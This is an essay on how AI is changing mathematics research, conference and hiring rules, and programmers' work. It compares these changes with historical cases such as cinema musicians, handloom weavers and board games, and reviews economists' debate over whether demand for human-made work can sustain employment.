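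The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replies that anyone may solve open problems, even a company people hate, and that nobody could enforce a ban. India can send inspectors to look for power looms, but a ban on using AI in mathematics would be harder to enforce because a mathematician with a chatbot leaves much less to inspect.

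Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect that mathematicians' race to be first will become pointless. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes their description of an "ownership culture" in which mathematicians compete for priority and the winners gain a lasting claim to fame. They illustrate the change with a city that uses gold as money until visitors arrive who can make gold from anything. They tell young mathematicians that "there is no race with AI to win". Etingof consults part-time for Anthropic, though he says he held his views before he took the job.

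That advice is easier to take for someone with a reputation and a permanent post. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) expect graduate students to suffer most. A student midway through a thesis may have chosen the problem because solving it first would lead to a job.

### Mathematicians who wanted to understand

Others were delighted, at least at first. The model had used Roman Sauer's favourite trick for turning one kind of geometric object into another to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". "I am stunned," he wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He had learned something about his own idea, and would have learned the same thing whoever had found the solutions.

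Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding and that theorems were always just its residue. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, saying that an argument counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. The disagreement is about whether to call the November result a proof, since the Riemann hypothesis is true either way.

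If understanding is the product, the November proof created a lot of work. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Claude's first written version ran to 250,000 pages, and that Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who had worked with Claude, dismissed it as "slop". McBurnett lists what people did within the next ten days. A team at Anthropic cut the 17 million lines of code to about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State wrote a 73-page one in which he states which steps he takes on trust. About ninety people checked a rival proof, written without AI, and found 293 false statements in it.

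AI did much of this work too. It wrote Rubinstein's explanation at his direction and drafted Adriazola's. So if mathematics is about understanding, what mathematicians get from the subject is safer than their jobs. Nobody else can understand a proof for them, but a university that wants clear explanations for its students might get them from a machine.

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, thinks people will still have plenty to do. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, breaks problem-solving into five stages:

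1. finding a proof
2. checking it
3. explaining it clearly
4. getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it
5. working it into the textbooks in its most natural form

AI has sped up the first two stages most, so proofs will pile up faster than people can digest them. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for the later stages, which have traditionally brought little prestige. He also suggests that journals refuse any result whose authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

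Tao gives a reason to value human explanations beyond their current quality. When people write up a proof, the parts they struggled with tend to show, perhaps in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. AI-polished text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. This advantage of human writing may be temporary, since Tao expects AI to get much better at exposition, and a future system could presumably learn to mark the hard parts.

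### What the STOC 2027 rules reward

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has rewritten its rules because a good paper no longer shows that its authors understand it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without knowing why anyone studies them. The new rules, which the organisers call experiments, include these:

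- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- At least one author must present the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose how.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare their slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper for a poor one without considering the paper's technical merits. They could therefore reject a correct solution to an important problem because none of its authors could explain it. Tao proposed something similar for journals.

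The cap does not seem to have kept submissions down. STOC received 1,665, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee expected. There might have been more without the cap, but most authors probably never had six papers to submit. Watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

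A recorded talk is also a fairly weak test, because an author could rehearse a script that AI wrote. Answering a stranger's questions is much harder to fake, but authors won't have to do that until the conference in June.

ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. This limit is easier to run than STOC's video requirement, but it restricts newcomers because they lack a record. The video at least lets unknown authors show that they understand their work.

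### How to judge a job candidate

Hiring committees have the same problem, with higher stakes. Lemire (2026, *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*) thinks someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good PhD thesis in a few weeks. Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, wants committees to say immediately which activities they will reward, so that students know what to work on (Harlev, 2026, *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*).

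*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reproduces a proposal by a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test the candidate's understanding of these works more thoroughly, for example by asking for a talk at a blackboard. The limit on papers has precedents in Europe. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts says that every hiring committee she has served on there asked for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few selected publications.

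The July 2026 date favours people who started earlier. Someone who published ten good papers before then can show all ten, while a student who began this autumn can never show more than three. That may be fair, since the older papers are better evidence of unaided skill, but it gives the students most affected by AI fewer ways to stand out.

Fortnow, a complexity theorist and former department chair, sees problems with the other evidence. Candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once committees start to judge them, and many recommendation letters already seem to be AI-written. He also worries that committees will reward candidates for having access to more expensive models. A blackboard talk avoids most of these problems, but a committee can't use it to tell whether a candidate discovered a proof or studied an AI's proof until they knew it well. Departments that adopt this test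 will in effect hire people who understand a proof, whether or not they discovered it.

### Programmers' output and skill

Researchers have been measuring AI's effects on programmers for longer than its effects on mathematicians. Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who got a tool that suggests the next lines of code completed about 26 per cent more tasks than those who didn't.

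METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards they thought it had saved them about 20 per cent of their time. Tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistake still matters, because many surveys of AI and productivity rely on people's own estimates.

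When METR tried to repeat the experiment later in 2025, it had trouble finding developers who would work without AI. It reported in February 2026 that between 30 and 50 per cent of participants had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, even though METR was paying them $50 an hour. This made the estimate of AI's effect on speed unreliable, since the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. But the developers' choices are better evidence than a questionnaire that many programmers prefer working with AI, at least for some tasks.

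Developers may prefer to work with AI tools without trusting them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, while 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of the results and 33 per cent trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66 per cent, was answers that were almost right.

Programmers may also learn less when they use AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior developers a coding task that required an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use AI. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. People who asked the AI to explain things did much better on the quiz than people who let it write everything. This fits the experience of Go professionals, who seem to have learned little until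 they could ask a program questions.

### Writing code and getting things built

Programmers who write about AI are divided along much the same lines as mathematicians. Nolan Lawson's *We Mourn Our Craft* (2026) is a lament for writing code by hand. Lawson expects to miss shaping a program like clay and being able to say "I made this." But he doesn't urge anyone to resist, because he thinks people with a mortgage and a family will end up using the tools. The people he describes keep their income by giving up their way of working, unlike the many handloom weavers who held on to theirs and became poor. Employment figures would not show the programmers' loss.

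Thomas Ptacek takes the opposite view in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025). He would enjoy making a table in his basement wood shop, but if his office needed one, he would buy it. He thinks employers pay programmers to solve practical problems, and that those who love finely made code can write it in their own time.

Les Orchard explains the split in *Grief and the AI Split* (2026) as one between programmers who always loved the code itself and those who put up with it because they wanted to see something work. Both groups used to do the same work, so nobody had much reason to notice the difference, and people may not even have known which group they belonged to.

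In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. One said they had thought they enjoyed writing code, but had discovered that they really enjoyed what they got out of it. Another found a day of prompting Claude much less fun than putting on some music and writing the program themselves. Some also missed their colleagues, who now took questions to Claude first. Because Anthropic sells Claude, its staff are probably keener on it than most programmers, so their regrets are stronger evidence than their enthusiasm.

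### Motivation after working with AI

Most experiments on whether AI help changes how people feel about a task involve writing, not code. Suqing Wu and colleagues published four online experiments with 3,562 participants in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. People did a short office task, such as writing an email, either with a chatbot or alone, and then did a different task alone. AI help improved the first piece of work but not the second. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, the researchers report that when people went from working with AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Motivation and boredom changed little among people who worked alone both times.

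The drop appeared after participants stopped using AI, so the experiments don't show that people disliked using it. Ordinary work may have seemed dull by comparison, or AI may have done the interesting part of the first task and left them disengaged. Participants also felt more in control once they were working alone. The results are most relevant to people who switch between working with and without AI, such as a programmer who uses it at work and hopes to enjoy coding by hand at the weekend. But the tasks were short and mattered little to the participants, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts more than a few minutes.

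People's sense of ownership seems to suffer as well. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them soon afterwards. The experiment was small, and results for student essays may not apply to programs that their authors will have to maintain for years.

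How people divide the work with AI may matter more than whether they use it. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* concludes that writers can become less satisfied and do worse work when they are passive in the early creative stages. Strong writers may lose more than weak ones when AI takes over the creative decisions. If programmers are similar, a person who designs a program and lets AI write the code might keep most of the satisfaction. Someone who only approves the AI's design would lose more, and the best programmers might lose the most.

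### What employers and universities are buying

Programming most resembles weaving plain cotton. Customers of a payroll system want it to pay people correctly, and few would pay extra for code typed by a person. Programmers might still prosper for a while, as handloom weavers did after machines made yarn cheap. Cheaper code could lead companies to order far more software, and they would then need people to decide what to build and check that it works. The weavers' good years ended when machines took over weaving too, and AI is already improving at both deciding what to build and checking it.

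AI may have affected young programmers first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that by July 2025 the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 per cent below its peak in late 2022. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates had risen, so AI was probably not the only cause.

For mathematicians who wanted to be first, research is now somewhat like correspondence chess, because every competitor can use the same machine. As a paid profession, mathematics looks more like professional Go, where institutions supply much of the money and the players' own associations decide who counts as a professional. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that universities pay mathematicians but largely let other mathematicians judge their work. The standards for that work have changed before. In sixteenth-century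 Italy, mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their best formulas secret.

Mathematicians could therefore decide to reward understanding, and universities might accept this. Braverman compares it to repricing gold after someone discovers alchemy, and sees nothing dishonest in it. It also wouldn't cost much, since he estimates that the whole American academic research community in mathematics is about 8,000 people. But newspapers also let Go players run their own game, and that didn't protect the prize money when readership fell.

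Braverman argues that society needs people who can follow what the machines are doing, because it can't govern a world run largely by AI if everyone simply accepts the output. A better machine might eventually take over catching errors, but only people can do the job if its purpose is to keep people in charge. In that case, a mathematician's understanding becomes a human-intrinsic good, like a concert pianist's performance.

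## Why some activities lasted and others did not

Chess and luxury watches come up often in arguments about AI because they did well. Someone looking for an encouraging example is unlikely to choose Japanese lacquer or British hand weaving. Suppose machines overtake people at 20 games, and each game has a one in ten chance of later becoming far more popular for an unrelated reason. The chance that at least one of them booms is then 88 per cent, and people will write about that game rather than the others.

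### Games that did not boom

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes this objection to using chess as an example. In Branwen's account, Deep Blue's victory brought a burst of publicity, little changed for about a decade, and the later boom had nothing to do with engines. Branwen asks whether backgammon, draughts (checkers) or the board game Arimaa boomed after computers mastered them, and how many games people passed over before choosing chess as their example.

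American membership figures support Branwen's account of the timing. Goichberg (2008) reports in *Across the Board* that the US Chess Federation's adult membership peaked at 33,075 in August 1995 and fell to 25,415 by the start of 2003. Total membership, including children, then fell from 94,937 to 80,799 by October 2008. But the adult decline began almost two years before Deep Blue won. Goichberg, then the federation's president, blamed the internet for drawing away players and magazine readers, and also criticised a rise in fees. People who left to play online hadn't given up chess, so these figures can't show that engines put anyone off the game.

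The evidence on draughts is incomplete. Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, entered the American national tournament in 1996 and scored 30 points out of 32 in the top division, where the best human scored 22. The university counted 70 entrants across all divisions, but there seems to be no continuous record of how many people have played since. In an undated interview with The Checker Maven, a British player called his country's club scene "virtually dead" but said the game was thriving elsewhere. Pool checkers, a variant with more mobile kings, drew about 50 players to its American championship in 1994, according to Winston-Salem Chronicle's *Tournament Returns to Winston for First Time Since 1979* (1994), and 68 in 2026, according to The Daily Memphian's *The art of pool checkers* (2026). Two tournaments are limited evidence, but they suggest neither a boom nor a collapse.

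The Netherlands has better figures, and national federations for both chess and draughts. Dutch chess clubs had 15,350 members in 2018, 13,737 in 2021 and 16,026 in 2025, according to KNSB's *Voortgangsrapportage november 2025* (2025). The draughts federation had about 3,600 members in spring 2024, a slight increase that came entirely from children (KNDB's *Conceptverslag Voorzittersoverleg 4 mei 2024* (2024)). It had been aiming for 5,000. KNDB's *Het meerjarenbeleidsplan 2025* (2026) attributes this to the pandemic and ageing clubs, and says that online play has grown considerably. It doesn't mention engines, but they can't explain why draughts has done worse than chess, because chess has them too.

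Arimaa lost an attraction that chess had never depended on, its difficulty for computers. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed it after Deep Blue's victory as a game that people could play with a chess set but that computers would play badly. In 2015 a program by David Wu, who later wrote the Go program KataGo, beat all three of its human opponents, and Syed soon announced that he would step down as the game's leader. People still hold a world championship every year. One player has won eight of the eleven since 2015, which may mean that few strong players take part, but there are no good figures for participation. There are no reliable participation figures for backgammon either from before and after the early 1990s, when IBM's TD-Gammon reached the level of the best players.

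Branwen is therefore right that machine mastery of a game doesn't cause a boom in its popularity. But none of these figures shows that machine mastery caused people to abandon a game, and the claim about meaning requires only that people keep playing and enjoying these games.

Branwen's other objection is a bigger problem for the employment claim. A superhuman chess program is no use outside chess, but a superhuman legal program could do the work that clients now pay lawyers for. Branwen asks how many lawyers could make a living by streaming, which we can't tell from games.

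### Cinema musicians and sound film

Silent films needed live music, so at first the film industry created jobs for musicians. Leiter (1953) estimates in *The Musicians and Petrillo* that the industry increased the number of musicians working in American theatres tenfold. In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced a system that played a recording in time with the film.

| | Musicians employed in American theatres |
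|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 |
| 1929 | more than 19,000 |
| 1930 | fewer than 14,000 |
| 1934 | 4,100 |
| 1950 | 4,085 |

Fifteen players at $60 a week cost a cinema $46,800 a year. Sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000, so it paid for itself in about four months, ignoring running costs. A pay cut could not have saved the orchestra, because if the equipment lasted five years, each player would have had to work for less than $4 a week to match its cost. The average weekly wage stayed at about $50 between 1929 and 1930, while more than a quarter of the jobs disappeared. The handloom weavers had kept their work for longer by accepting lower rates.

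The Depression began while cinemas were switching to sound film, so the US government looked for a city where it could separate the effects of the two on musicians' jobs. It chose Washington because every cinema there had installed sound and it thought the city had suffered less from the Depression than others of its size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1931) reports that sound film displaced 60 per cent of the musicians in the city's white cinemas and 91 per cent of those in its Black cinemas. Of the 70 or so still working in the white cinemas, 61 played in three large ones that also put on vaudeville acts. The 23 neighbourhood cinemas in the study had one organist between them. The musicians who kept their jobs mostly worked in cinemas where people came partly to see a live show.

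Few other jobs were open to the displaced musicians. Leiter says the film studios created only about 200 jobs, and that by 1929 symphony orchestras had 20 applicants for every vacancy. The projectionists' union grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, but the new projectionists were not former musicians. *The Birth of the Talkies* quotes a government case study of a pianist who had earned about $40 a week. He now hoped to work as a translator, and some days his family did not know where the next day's food would come from.

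### The campaign for live music

Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, refused to stop members from making recordings, because he thought nobody could block new technology forever. He hoped to persuade audiences instead. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* quotes his prediction that "the public will tire of mechanical music". Time's *Music* describes a 1929 advertisement, placed in some 600 newspapers, in which a robot plucks a harp while a dog howls. In 1930 the union founded the Music Defense League, and more than three million people joined by sending in a coupon.

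Signing a coupon was free and didn't commit anyone to avoiding sound films. Weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010). Audiences may have come to hear the actors speak, so the rise doesn't prove that they preferred recorded music. People who missed the orchestra usually couldn't pay extra to have it back. Cinema owners had already chosen the cheaper recorded score, so people could either watch the film with it or stay at home. New York musicians picketed cinemas in 1936 and 1937 but won no lasting gains.

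Live music recovered, but mostly outside the cinema. The union's membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934 and then began a long rise, partly because the end of Prohibition brought back nightclubs and restaurants that served alcohol. Membership is only a rough guide to paid work. By 1950 theatres employed about as many musicians as in 1934, mostly for musicals, plays, vaudeville, opera and ballet, and only 18 of them were organists.

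An orchestra still had to record the music for sound films, but one recording replaced thousands of live performances. People can therefore insist on human musicians and still employ very few of them.

### The cases compared

For games, the "Bought for" column shows what spectators and sponsors pay for. The table compares the number of jobs with the number before the machine arrived, or with the earliest reliable figure.

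| | Bought for | Can buyers or opponents detect machine help? | Does a rule exclude it? | Who pays | Jobs | Typical income | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton weaving | Use | Few cared | No | Merchants | Nearly all gone | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Indian handlooms | Both | Often not | For 11 kinds of cloth | Households, with state support | Falling | Very low | Falling |
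| Arts and Crafts workshops | Provenance | Often not | No | Well-off households | Few, often short-lived | Unclear | Many amateurs |
| Japanese traditional crafts | Both | Official mark helps | Only for the mark | Households, tourists | Down four-fifths | Sales per worker fell | Unclear |
| Swiss mechanical watches | Provenance, brand | Partly | No | Mostly wealthy buyers abroad | Down two-thirds, then half recovered | Unclear | Unclear |
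| Etsy crafts | Both | Often not | Partly | Ordinary shoppers | Few full-time | Very low | Millions of sellers |
| Cinema music | Use, as part of a film | Easily | No | Cinema owners | Down four-fifths | Steady for those who stayed | Unclear |
| Chess, engines banned | Provenance | Often, but not always | Yes | Sponsors, fans, pupils | Few | Low outside the top | Far higher |
| Correspondence chess | Few spectators | No need | No | Mostly the players | Hardly any | Hardly any | Small |
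| Professional Go | Provenance | Often, but not always | Yes | Newspapers, companies | Limited by associations | High only at the top | Falling in Japan |
| Mathematical research | Use, understanding | Often not | Rarely | Universities, governments | Too early to tell | Too early | Too early |
| Programming | Use | Few care | Rarely | Employers | Fewer young developers | Too early | Too early |

### What helped activities last

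Any pattern in the table is a hypothesis, because there are only a dozen cases and several are famous for having survived. The outcomes also coincided with wars, pandemics and changes in fashion.

The trades that kept paying people well usually had customers who cared who made the product or how. People bought cotton cloth and cinema music to use, whoever made them, and both trades lost most of their jobs. But customers who cared were not enough to save Japan's kimono makers, because someone could admire a handmade kimono and have nowhere to wear it. A trade can also keep jobs without such customers if the law stops power looms from competing, as with India's towel weavers.

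A rule against machines matters most in contests. Correspondence chess allows engines, and many of its games end in draws. Banning machines keeps over-the-board chess and Go worth watching, but it doesn't guarantee an audience. Japanese Go has the same kind of ban as chess, yet it has lost most of its players since 2010. Swiss watchmaking, which is not a contest, recovered even though machines made most of the parts.

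Human workers are not safe just because everybody can tell their work from a machine's. Most cinema musicians lost their jobs within about five years, although nobody could mistake a loudspeaker for fifteen people in an orchestra pit. Being able to tell the difference helps only buyers who care about it and have a choice. Many buyers on Etsy do care, and honest makers there lose sales because the difference is hard to tell.

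Jobs also depend on how many customers one worker can serve. A finisher can polish only a limited number of watch parts in a day, so more orders for hand-finished watches mean more work for finishers. A recording or a chess video can reach another million people without employing another person. Kimono making is an exception here too, because each formal kimono takes a lot of work, but that creates no jobs when families stop ordering them.

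Unpaid activities depend instead on a steady supply of newcomers. Being cheap and easy to start helped online chess, but Go is also nearly free to play and has very strong programs, and it is still declining in Japan. Newcomers often came because of a person or a story, such as Fujii Sota in shogi or the heroine of a television series. Dutch draughts gets new players mainly through schools, which is slow work for volunteers. For children, knowing somebody who plays seems to matter much more than whether a machine plays better.

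### How AI differs from earlier machines

The power loom only wove cloth, so weavers' children could find work on the railways or in heavy industry. AI may learn many new tasks at about the same time as people do, which would make the long-run prospects for employment worse than the weavers' story suggests. This doesn't worsen the prospects for hobbies, and people with less paid work may have more time for them.

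AI is also reaching many occupations at once. Cinema musicians faced a somewhat similar problem, because the Depression was destroying jobs in other industries just as they needed new ones. If programmers, illustrators and clerks lose work together, more people will compete for jobs in teaching, care and craft, which would lower pay there. But output fell in the Depression, whereas AI should raise it, and whoever receives the extra income could spend it on human work. Total demand for human work could therefore rise or fall.

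Earlier machines copied products but not the people who made them. A factory could copy an ikat pattern but couldn't answer a customer's letter in the weaver's voice, whereas AI can imitate an author's style, a singer's voice or a friendly shopkeeper's manner. Even sound film needed musicians for each new score. James Petrillo, who later led the musicians' union, complained that musicians were destroying their own jobs by making recordings, but they were still hired to make them. With an AI system trained on old recordings, a studio can produce a new score without hiring musicians.

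This makes provenance a weaker protection than it was for watches or concerts, at least for anything people buy through a screen. Buyers who want a human author will have to trust a label, and those who only want the author's style can get it for much less. Work done in person should hold up better, because diners can see who serves them and concert audiences can watch the pianist. Human work will probably shift towards live performance and face-to-face services, though it is unclear how many people those could employ.

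Unlike the power loom, AI can teach people, and this is the most hopeful difference for participation. Chess and Go programs have helped people play better. Someone who wants to learn a craft but has no teacher left nearby could at least get patient explanations from AI, though they would still have to practise by hand. Using AI doesn't guarantee that people learn, as the experiment with junior programmers showed.

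AI teaching is mostly bad for professionals. Free AI lessons compete with the coaching that many chess and Go players live on, and better-taught amateurs may undercut professional craftspeople. AI teaching could therefore lead more people to make pots but fewer to earn a living from it.

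## Whether demand for human-made work could employ most people

If machines do most useful work, employment will depend on how much people will pay for something because a person does it. The economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell agree that richer people spend more on human services. Imas thinks this will largely outweigh spending on all the other things that machines give people to buy, but Trammell thinks it won't.

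### From cheaper goods to new jobs

Imas begins with Starbucks, which has long been able to buy machines that make most of its drinks. The company automated more of the work to raise its thin profit margins, then decided this had been a mistake and began to put more baristas in each shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that details such as handwritten notes on cups had persuaded more customers to sit down and stay. Imas thinks much of the economy will follow, in four steps:

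1. AI makes commodities cheaper.
2. People can buy what they bought before and have money left over, so their real incomes rise.
3. They spend much of the extra money on things for which the human provider matters, such as care, teaching and restaurant meals.
4. Employers need people to provide these things, so jobs move there.

Something similar happened to farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Americans eat more than they did then but spend a smaller share of their income on food. Workers moved to factories and then to services, a kind of shift economists call structural change.

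The third step depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on a good rises when income rises by one per cent. A good with an elasticity above one is a luxury and takes a growing share of people's budgets as their incomes rise. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) estimate that the average American household's elasticity is 0.37 for farm products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. In their model, fitted to 39 countries since the Second World War, rising incomes account for more than 73 per cent of the predicted movement of jobs between these sectors, and changing prices account for the rest. This supports Imas, whose argument depends on people wanting more services as they get richer.

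The same paper's cross-country data include less encouraging figures, such as an elasticity of only 1.04 for services in the Netherlands in 2000. Suppose people spend 40 per cent of their income on services, and their income then rises tenfold. Services would make up about 63 per cent of their spending if the elasticity stayed at 1.20, but about 44 per cent if it stayed at 1.04.

Services are also a much broader category than Imas's relational sector. When Comin and colleagues divided the economy more finely, spending on finance, insurance and property rose most strongly with income. In rich countries, spending on community, social and personal services rose less with income than spending on manufactured goods. Spending on restaurants and hotels rose more strongly, but the data combine them with shops and wholesalers, and leave out government services, which probably include many schools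 and hospitals. The long rise of services is therefore weak evidence that people will pay for human company, because it includes services, such as insurance, that a machine can sell.

In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) calculates the share of each product's price that goes to labour, including labour at suppliers, and finds that richer households buy more labour-intensive products. In his 2018 draft, labour's share of household spending is 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th. Until the early 1980s, rising incomes increased American demand for labour-intensive products enough to roughly offset the replacement of workers by equipment. Equipment prices then began to fall faster, and labour's share of income fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007.

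The effect Imas relies on exists, but technology has outweighed it once before. Hubmer's measure also doesn't distinguish buyers who want a person from buyers who have no alternative. A haircut takes a lot of labour because no machine cuts hair well, and some customers might switch to one that did.

Imas also cites household budgets. In 2022 the fifth of American households with the highest incomes spent 4.3 times as much as the fifth with the lowest, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a similar overall gap for 2025, when the top fifth spent $159,512 and the bottom fifth $37,935. But the top fifth's income before tax was almost 16 times the bottom fifth's. Taxes explain some of the difference between the income gap and the spending gap, but the rich also save more, so much of their extra income isn't spent on services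 like restaurant meals or tutoring.

The categories Imas mentions are small, too. In 2024, the average household devoted 4.6 per cent of its spending to entertainment, which includes televisions, and 2 per cent to education (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). Even the top fifth spent only $4,492 on education (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Expenditures*, 2025), partly because taxes pay for most American schools.

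Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and says the argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change. Countries that make commodities for the rich might lose their customers to machines without gaining new ones.

### How a mild taste for human work could dominate

Trammell doubts that people will spend most of their income on human work, but he gives a simple example in which they do. A consumer's wellbeing, u, depends on the quantity of machine-made goods, K, and of human services, L:

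u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, machine-made goods can add at most 10 to wellbeing and human services at most 1, so people would much rather lose every concert than lose their machines. But machines can multiply while the number of people stays about the same, so labor (L) can stay at 1 as the stock of machines (K) grows.

To find the labour share, we need prices. These are proportional to marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit, because otherwise people could gain by buying more of one thing and less of the other. One more unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−K), and one more unit of human services adds e^(−1), or about 0.368. Multiplying each by its quantity gives relative spending. At K = 5:

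- Machine-made goods: 5 × 10e^(−5) ≈ 0.337
- Human services: 1 × 0.368 = 0.368

The labour share is 0.368 divided by the total of 0.705, or 52 per cent. The same calculation gives 9 per cent at K = 1 and 99 per cent at K = 10. At K = 10, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend nearly all their income on each other's work.

Human services are also a luxury in this example. Trammell calculates that, at K = 5, someone with less than 38 per cent of the average budget buys none, while an immensely rich person spends about five-sixths of their money on them. Standard economic models of automation tend to miss these possibilities because they lump all goods together and assume that rich and poor divide their spending in the same way.

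### Other scarce things, and scarce time

Trammell lists several things besides human work that machines can't multiply: natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals, flight paths for private jets and products under patent. If people had plenty of everything else, they might bid up the price of beach houses instead of piano recitals. Mining alone makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation.

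People may also keep buying machine-made things because their rivals do. A company facing a lawsuit needs better legal software than its opponent, however good both programs are. Armies and advertisers are in the same position. Some people may never run out of uses for machines, for example if they want to live as long as possible.

Human services also take up the buyer's time. Trammell would pay not to watch most films, because he has better things to do. Suppose an evening at a concert is worth 1 to someone and an evening of machine-made entertainment is worth 1.5. That person should skip the concert even if the ticket is free. Similarly, a dinner cooked by a person takes the place of one cooked by a machine, and a handmade chair takes up room in the house.

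Some of the historical cases fit this explanation. Japanese families moved into flats with no room for a lacquer dinner service, and teenagers who might once have learned Go now have video games. But the explanation applies less well to care. Someone who needs help getting dressed will spend that time dressing whoever helps, and a childminder gives parents more free time.

### Coca-Cola and the Mongolian singers

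The range of machine-made goods doesn't stay fixed, and for Trammell this is another reason for doubt. He changes the formula so that a number N represents how much the available range of machine-made goods can offer:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

An extra machine-made good now adds e^(−K/N). Suppose inventors raise N as fast as the quantity of goods grows, keeping K/N at 0.5. Then an extra good is always worth e^(−0.5), or about 0.607, so people keep wanting more. The table compares this with a world where invention stops at N = 10. Human services stay at L = 1 in both.

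| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour share if invention stops | Labour share if invention keeps up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 11% |
| 20 | 12% | 3% |
| 50 | 52% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.6% |

If invention keeps up, a worker's pay always buys about 0.6 units of machine-made goods, while the total quantity of these goods rises twentyfold. Workers in this example get no poorer, but they miss out on nearly all the growth.

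Coca-Cola shows how new varieties can erode the value of a unique product. Only the Coca-Cola Company can sell Coca-Cola Original, and it can limit the supply to keep the price up. Trammell says this is an even better position than workers would have, unless they all joined a single union. If the only rival had been an unlimited supply of 7Up, people would have tired of it and paid more and more for Coke. But other companies, and Coca-Cola itself, kept inventing drinks, and Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today.

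Trammell applies the same reasoning to Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend almost everything on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive a tiny share of spending, because people invented cars and smartphones.

The examples are good reasons not to assume that today's list of products is complete. But while a new drink can quench the same thirst as Coke, it is less clear that a new gadget can replace a friend's company or a teacher's praise. The Mongolian economist would also have done better to bet on teachers and doctors, who make up a much larger share of the workforce now than they did then.

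How fast people find uses for new machines matters as much as how fast they build them. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell said that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, could be read gloomily, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. Patel pointed out that computing's share of the economy has shrunk even as the number of transistors grew rapidly. More recently, though, the rent for one kind of AI chip rose above its level of three years earlier because better AI had made the chip more useful. Trammell's prediction requires such new uses to keep appearing.

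### What today's rich can tell us

Imas doesn't think the history of artisans settles the question, because most of their customers were too poor to care who made a shirt or a chair. Once machine-made goods are cheap enough, Imas expects people to buy from human makers again. Trammell's own formula allows for this, since the labour share falls from 29 per cent at K = 0.1 to 9 per cent at K = 1 before it begins to rise. Imas also points to billionaires, who could buy any machine-made product but spend heavily on handmade clothes, original art and meals cooked by chefs.

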